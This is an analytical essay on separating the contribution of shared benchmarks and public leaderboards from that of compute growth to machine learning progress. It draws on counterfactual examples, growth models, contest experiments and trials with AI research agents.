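Defenders of benchmarks often compare them with a world that has no quantitative testing. Koch and Peterson's account of AI research before 1987 offers one such contrast. Benchmarks look enormously valuable in this comparison, but so would any other form of measurement. Machine learning is also hard to imagine in such a world, because a neural network learns by reducing a numerical error on its training examples, so its developers have some measure of performance even if they never publish it.

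The claims that Donoho and Hardt make for open challenges and leaderboards require a comparison with a world in which tests were private. Their real disagreement with defenders of compute is about that world, where the defenders say researchers with enough compute would have found workable methods without leaderboards. BP's oil wells and web search give the defenders some support.

Defenders of compute who call it essential are imagining a world in which compute stopped growing. The handwriting benchmark of 1959 comes close to this case, since a few groups shared a test but had slow computers and little data. A defender of benchmarks can agree that progress would have been poor without more compute, because that doesn't show that shared tests were useless once compute grew.

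It could therefore be true that machine learning needs measurement, that sharing the tests saved the field a few years, and that neither would have achieved much on the computers of 1990.

### When two causes depend on each other

Even with the alternative settled, there may be no single number for the contribution of benchmarks. In this invented example, the figures are points of progress over some period:

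| | No benchmarks | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No growth in compute | 0 | 1 |
| Growth in compute | 2 | 10 |

Suppose growth in compute alone yields a gain of 2, benchmarks alone yield 1, and both together yield 10. Removing benchmarks lowers the gain from 10 to 2, a loss of 8. Removing the growth in compute lowers it from 10 to 1, a loss of 9. The two losses add up to 17, more than the whole gain, because 7 of the 10 points appear only when both causes are present, and removing either cause removes all 7.

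The Shapley value gives benchmarks the average of 1 and 8, or 4.5 points, and compute the average of 2 and 9, or 5.5. These shares add up to 10 because the method splits the 7 joint points evenly.

The contribution of benchmarks is therefore 10%, 45% or 80% of the gain, depending on how it is calculated. Benchmarks would have produced 10% of the gain on old computers, and the field would have lost 80% of it without them while compute grew. The 45% figure divides the credit fairly but doesn't correspond to any of the four cases. None of these figures would help a funder decide whether to pay for one more benchmark, which might add almost nothing to a field that already has hundreds.

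Similarly, in the SAT experiment, better software and a newer computer together added more than the sum of their separate gains. But causes can also replace each other. If companies could do nearly as well with private tests, compute without shared benchmarks might yield 9 points in the example instead of 2, and removing the benchmarks would reduce the gain by only 1 point.

Economists face the same problem with other inputs to research. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, start from a growth model in which the inputs multiply:

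$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto K^{\beta} L^{\gamma} A^{\theta}$$

$A$ is the stock of ideas, $K$ is research capital such as computers, and $L$ is research labour. The exponents set how much each contributes. If either capital or labour fell to zero, no new ideas would appear, so each would get 100% of the credit under the removal test.

Other models let one input make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The first indicated that compute and researchers' labour could substitute for each other. The second, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, gave a conflicting result. Companies keep records of their spending on computers and staff, but there is no similar measure of how much benchmarking a company or field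 uses, so it would be even harder to estimate how benchmarks and compute combine.

### How benchmarks and compute affect each other

The example also treats benchmarks and compute as independent, but each affects the other. Good benchmark results attract investment, which companies spend on compute. More compute lets new methods succeed, and successful methods make old benchmarks too easy, so researchers build new ones. Results on those can attract more investment.

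The step from benchmarks to investment has the least evidence. *Reality Check* (2025) says, as a general observation, that benchmarks can influence research priorities and investment cycles. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on compute to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, but that is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. The surge of company research after ImageNet is a more important example, although Ahmed and Wahed could not separate the contest's effect from that of deep learning itself.

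The step from compute to methods has better support. The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found a similar pattern for other improvements, and reported that those that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write in *The Benchmark Lottery* that researchers lose interest in a benchmark once they consider it solved, and that someone often proposes a harder version. For example, SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, got a second version after programs matched human scores on the first. The cycle has become faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that models can now master within months a benchmark its designers expected to last for years.

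Holding compute constant removes part of the effect of benchmarks, because benchmarks can lead a field to use more compute. Suppose a field with a benchmark increases its compute 100-fold over a decade, but would have managed only a tenfold increase without it. Each tenfold increase adds 10 points of progress, and the benchmark adds another 5 by helping researchers choose better methods. The field gains 25 points with the benchmark and would have gained 10 without it, so the benchmark's full effect is 15 points. A comparison that holds compute constant would count only 5 of them.

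An analyst who compares fields with equal compute will find only the 5 points from better choices. The other 10 will look like an effect of compute, although the benchmark brought in the money for it. The 5-point figure is a reasonable estimate of how much benchmarks help when compute is held fixed. It understates how much progress would have been lost without them, because companies would also have bought fewer computers.

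Even the 5 points may be hard to recover. A field that attracted just as much compute without a benchmark probably had some other advantage, such as an obvious market. If that advantage also brought in better researchers, as may have happened in web search, the field would progress quickly for reasons unrelated to compute, and benchmarks would look less useful than they were.

Success leads to new benchmarks, which distorts comparisons in the other direction. Fields that advance quickly use up their tests and need new ones, so benchmarks would be common in fast-moving fields even if they had no effect on speed.

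### What frozen compute would remove

The counterfactual for compute has the same problem, since a field with frozen compute would also lose some of its better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the factor by which better methods multiply training compute, and $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Halving the growth rate of $E$ therefore eventually halves the growth rate of $A$. If $E$ stopped growing, methods would still improve, but the growth rate of $A$ would fall towards zero.

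Whitfill and colleagues apply this to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with 50% reliability, which has doubled about every seven months since 2019. They conclude that the growth of this length is proportional to the growth of compute. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. They acknowledge that other theories would also predict this.

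The proportional result depends on their assumption that only experimental compute limits research. In an appendix, they sketch a version in which researchers' labour also matters. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives estimates that can be used in this version: OpenAI's compute has grown at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, and compute has a weight of about two thirds. Compute then contributes $0.67 \times 1.3 = 0.87$ to the growth of research effort, and staff contribute $0.33 \times 0.85 = 0.28$. On these figures, freezing compute would eventually cut the pace of algorithmic progress by about three quarters, rather than stop it entirely.

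Neither version has a term for benchmarks. If shared tests make each experiment more informative, they raise the value of compute, and that benefit appears in the models as part of the effect of compute.

### Scores from a world without benchmarks

Almost every study of progress in AI measures it with benchmark scores. A world without ImageNet would have no ImageNet error rates to compare with the real ones. It might have had another record of progress, but that record could have been misleading, like the early reports of progress in protein structure prediction that CASP's first blind test contradicted.

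Researchers can sometimes get missing results by running old programs on a new test, as Fichte and colleagues did with SAT solvers, but they cannot run programs that nobody wrote.

Suppose researchers could obtain an image classifier from a world with only private tests, where its developers might have worked on photographs their customers sent in. It would probably do worse on ImageNet than a classifier from the actual world, whose developers had spent years on ImageNet, but it might do better on the customers' photographs. Any single test favours the world whose researchers practised for it, so comparing the two classifiers on ImageNet would overstate the loss from removing ImageNet.

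Averaging many tests helps only partly, because the result can depend on which tests are chosen. Dehghani and colleagues examined the scores of more than 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six different models came first depending on which four were chosen.

The amount of progress to be explained can also depend on how researchers read the same results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine learning experiments. The leading models' ability had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by how much compute they needed to match a human expert's result. When measured by final scores alone, it had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no recent acceleration. An explanation of progress would have to account for a sudden change under the first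 measure but not the second.

The same problem affects claims that a missing benchmark has held something back. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems still can't keep learning over long periods partly because there is no strong benchmark for it. That may be right, but without an agreed test it is hard to tell how far this ability lags behind others or whether it is improving. The systems' inability could also explain why there is no strong benchmark, since researchers have little use for a test that every system fails.

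Outcomes outside benchmarks, such as the time people spend searching or the share of code changes that developers accept, would exist in each of these counterfactual worlds. They are fairer measures but much less sensitive. For example, the results of Hua's study of programmers were consistent with a stronger model making either no difference or a useful one.

### Whether rivals would have found the same methods

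A common argument against crediting benchmarks is that someone else would have found the same methods anyway. The history partly supports this. Hidden Markov models and matrix factorization both predated the contests that made them popular, and speech researchers had used neural networks on graphics processors before AlexNet. If AlexNet's designers had not entered the ImageNet contest, another team might well have won with a similar network soon afterwards.

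But that rival team would also have used ImageNet, and may have taken up the problem because of the contest. Without one winner, the contest would still have been there for another team to win, so the argument shows that no single team was essential. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen without the contest and all its entrants. In the speech and film examples, the contests contributed by showing that existing ideas worked.

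Rivals may also find different methods. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, had AI agents improve the training of a small language model, starting from a version that other agents had already improved. A team of agents made seven further improvements, the first of which was to change the order of two steps inside the network. A single agent with the same starting point made 100 attempts, never proposed that change, and found no improvements. Both could measure their results, so a good test does not guarantee that different searchers will find the same improvements.

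A method that wins on a benchmark attracts more work, which improves it further. An early win could therefore determine which method becomes good, as well as show which one already is. Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress the same time, talent and computing power would have produced with a different class of models.

If researchers would have found a method a few years later without the benchmark, the benchmark still deserves credit for those years. Suppose a contest leads researchers to adopt, three years early, a method that saves 90% of the compute. The field can do ten times as much with its computers for three years, and after that it uses the same method it would have used without the contest. The lasting effect is small unless the early success attracts investment or leads to further discoveries. Much of the disagreement about whether benchmarks mattered could be about whether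 such a head start fades or compounds.

The argument from rivals also applies to compute. Nvidia developed its graphics processors for video games, and if it hadn't, another chipmaker might have sold similar ones. If a likely replacement is enough to deny credit, then neither benchmarks nor any particular supply of compute caused much of the progress.

### Trials with benchmarks and contests

Experiments could answer narrower versions of these questions. A funder could, for example, release benchmarks for similar tasks at different times. It might collect recordings in twenty languages that speech researchers have neglected, publish benchmarks for ten of them at random, and hold back the other ten for three years. It would also keep a hidden test for every language, which would solve the problem of missing scores. The estimated effect would be

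$$(R_1 - R_0) - (D_1 - D_0)$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the average accuracies before and after the three years for languages with a released benchmark, and $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the same for the delayed ones. If accuracy rose by 12 points in the first group and 7 in the second, the estimate would be 5 points.

Methods developed for one language often work for others, which would raise scores on the languages whose benchmarks were delayed and lead the trial to underestimate the benchmarks' usefulness. Researchers might also drop those languages to work on the ones with released benchmarks, and the trial would then overestimate how useful benchmarks are for the field as a whole. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on machine learning benchmarks.

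Funders could also choose contests by lottery. They normally pay for contests in areas that look promising, so progress would tend to follow even if the contests did nothing. A funder with forty good proposals and enough money for twenty could fund twenty at random and, some years later, compare progress in the funded and unfunded areas.

Existing trials address narrower questions. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2016) used data on 2,775 people who had been randomly assigned to 755 programming contests. Most did worse when they faced more competitors, while the most skilled did better. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) reports a randomised trial of different ways to award prizes. Neither study compares having a contest with having none.

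Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each can discover. This would avoid the selection bias in the statistical studies. If the experimenters also gave a random half of the researchers access to a shared benchmark, they could measure all four cells of the earlier example. Ho and Whitfill warn that such results may not hold for the largest models, which few organisations can afford to train.

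### Hidden and public leaderboards

The effect of letting contestants see one another's scores is easier to test. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studies 57 large contests on Kaggle, a website for prediction contests. All had public leaderboards, so the paper fits a model of how contestants decide whether to continue or quit, and uses it to simulate the same contests with the leaderboard hidden. It estimates that a public leaderboard increases the number of entries by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average, but lowers the best score in about a fifth of the contests.

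They also ran an experiment with 220 students in 44 small contests, half of which had a leaderboard. The students had ten days to predict the values of a function, and the best entry in each contest won a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard drew roughly 39 entries on average, compared with 8 in those without one. Their best scores were 0.057 higher, a large difference given that the average across all contests was 0.192.

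These two results may measure different things. In the simulations without a leaderboard, contestants still know their own scores, so the simulations compare shared feedback with private feedback. The researchers who ran the student trial write that players got no feedback in contests without a leaderboard, which is closer to a world without testing. This may explain the trial's much larger effect, which would include the benefit of knowing one's own score. But the tasks and contestants differed too much to compare the two effect sizes directly.

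A public leaderboard can also discourage people. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, analyse a contest in which players repeatedly choose whether to pay for another random draw, and the highest draw at the end wins. In the last round, if the leader stops, a player who is behind expects to gain

$$v\,(1 - F(s)) - c$$

from one more draw, where $v$ is the prize, $c$ is the cost of a draw, $s$ is the leader's score, and $F(s)$ is the chance that a draw falls below it. When $s$ is high enough, this is negative and the player gives up. A player who sees only their own score doesn't know that they are so far behind and may continue.

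Hudja and colleagues show that a leaderboard can therefore reduce effort and the expected winning result in a short contest, but that it improves the result if the contest is long enough. Their laboratory experiment largely confirmed the predictions for short contests. Machine learning benchmarks usually stay open for years, so they are more like the long contests. Their users also learn from one another's published methods, which neither study allowed for.

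### AI agents as research groups

With AI agents, researchers can repeat the same research effort under different rules. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, had ten agents improve a small language model in the Parameter Golf contest. In one run, the agents could read a shared record of earlier experiments, including scores and failures. In another, they saw only the current best score. After 200 experiments each, the first run had produced 16 improvements and the second only 3.

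The difference is striking, but the comparison isn't a clean test of shared against private scores, because agents without the record lost the details of their own earlier experiments as well as everyone else's. They exceeded the contest's time limit in 61.5% of their experiments, against 19.0% for the other group, partly because they kept forgetting how close to the limit they were. An agent working alone made 14 improvements, so lacking other agents' results was probably not the main handicap.

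Gao and colleagues came closer to the comparison with private tests. In one version of their experiment, each agent saw only its own results. The researchers compared this with the full system, in which agents shared results, criticised one another's plans and formed teams.

| Task | Measure | Full system | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a heart-related side effect of drugs | Classification score, higher is better | 0.867 | 0.853 |
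| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | Correlation, higher is better | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Predicting communication between cells | Odds ratio, higher is better | 0.924 | 0.435 |
| Training a small language model | Bits per byte, lower is better | 0.9777 | 0.9833 |

The benefit ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the score. In the language model task, isolated agents moved the score from 0.998 to 0.9833, about 72% of the full system's gain. Agents that shared results but could not reorganise their teams ended at the same score, which suggests that sharing results alone was not enough to produce the full system's advantage on that task.

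Neither experiment removed the score entirely. Jaffe and Sherburn's method for TasteVal could be adapted to do so. In their tests, one AI model designs the experiments and another writes the code. The designer sees its score on one set of examples, while a hidden set determines the final result. An experimenter could show some designers no scores, others only their own, and others everyone's, and still compare all of them on the hidden set. Repeating this with different compute budgets would cover all three imagined worlds on a small scale. Such runs are becoming practical, since the best model Jaffe and Sherburn tested outperformed their human experts at about a thirtieth of the cost.

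The agents would still know the transformer and thousands of other methods from their training data, and the researchers who developed those methods used benchmarks. Ning and colleagues found that their agents mostly combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer. Agents also don't choose a field because of a famous contest or persuade a company to buy more processors. These experiments can estimate how much shared scores help a fixed group of researchers search for better methods, but they leave out the people and money that a benchmark attracts.
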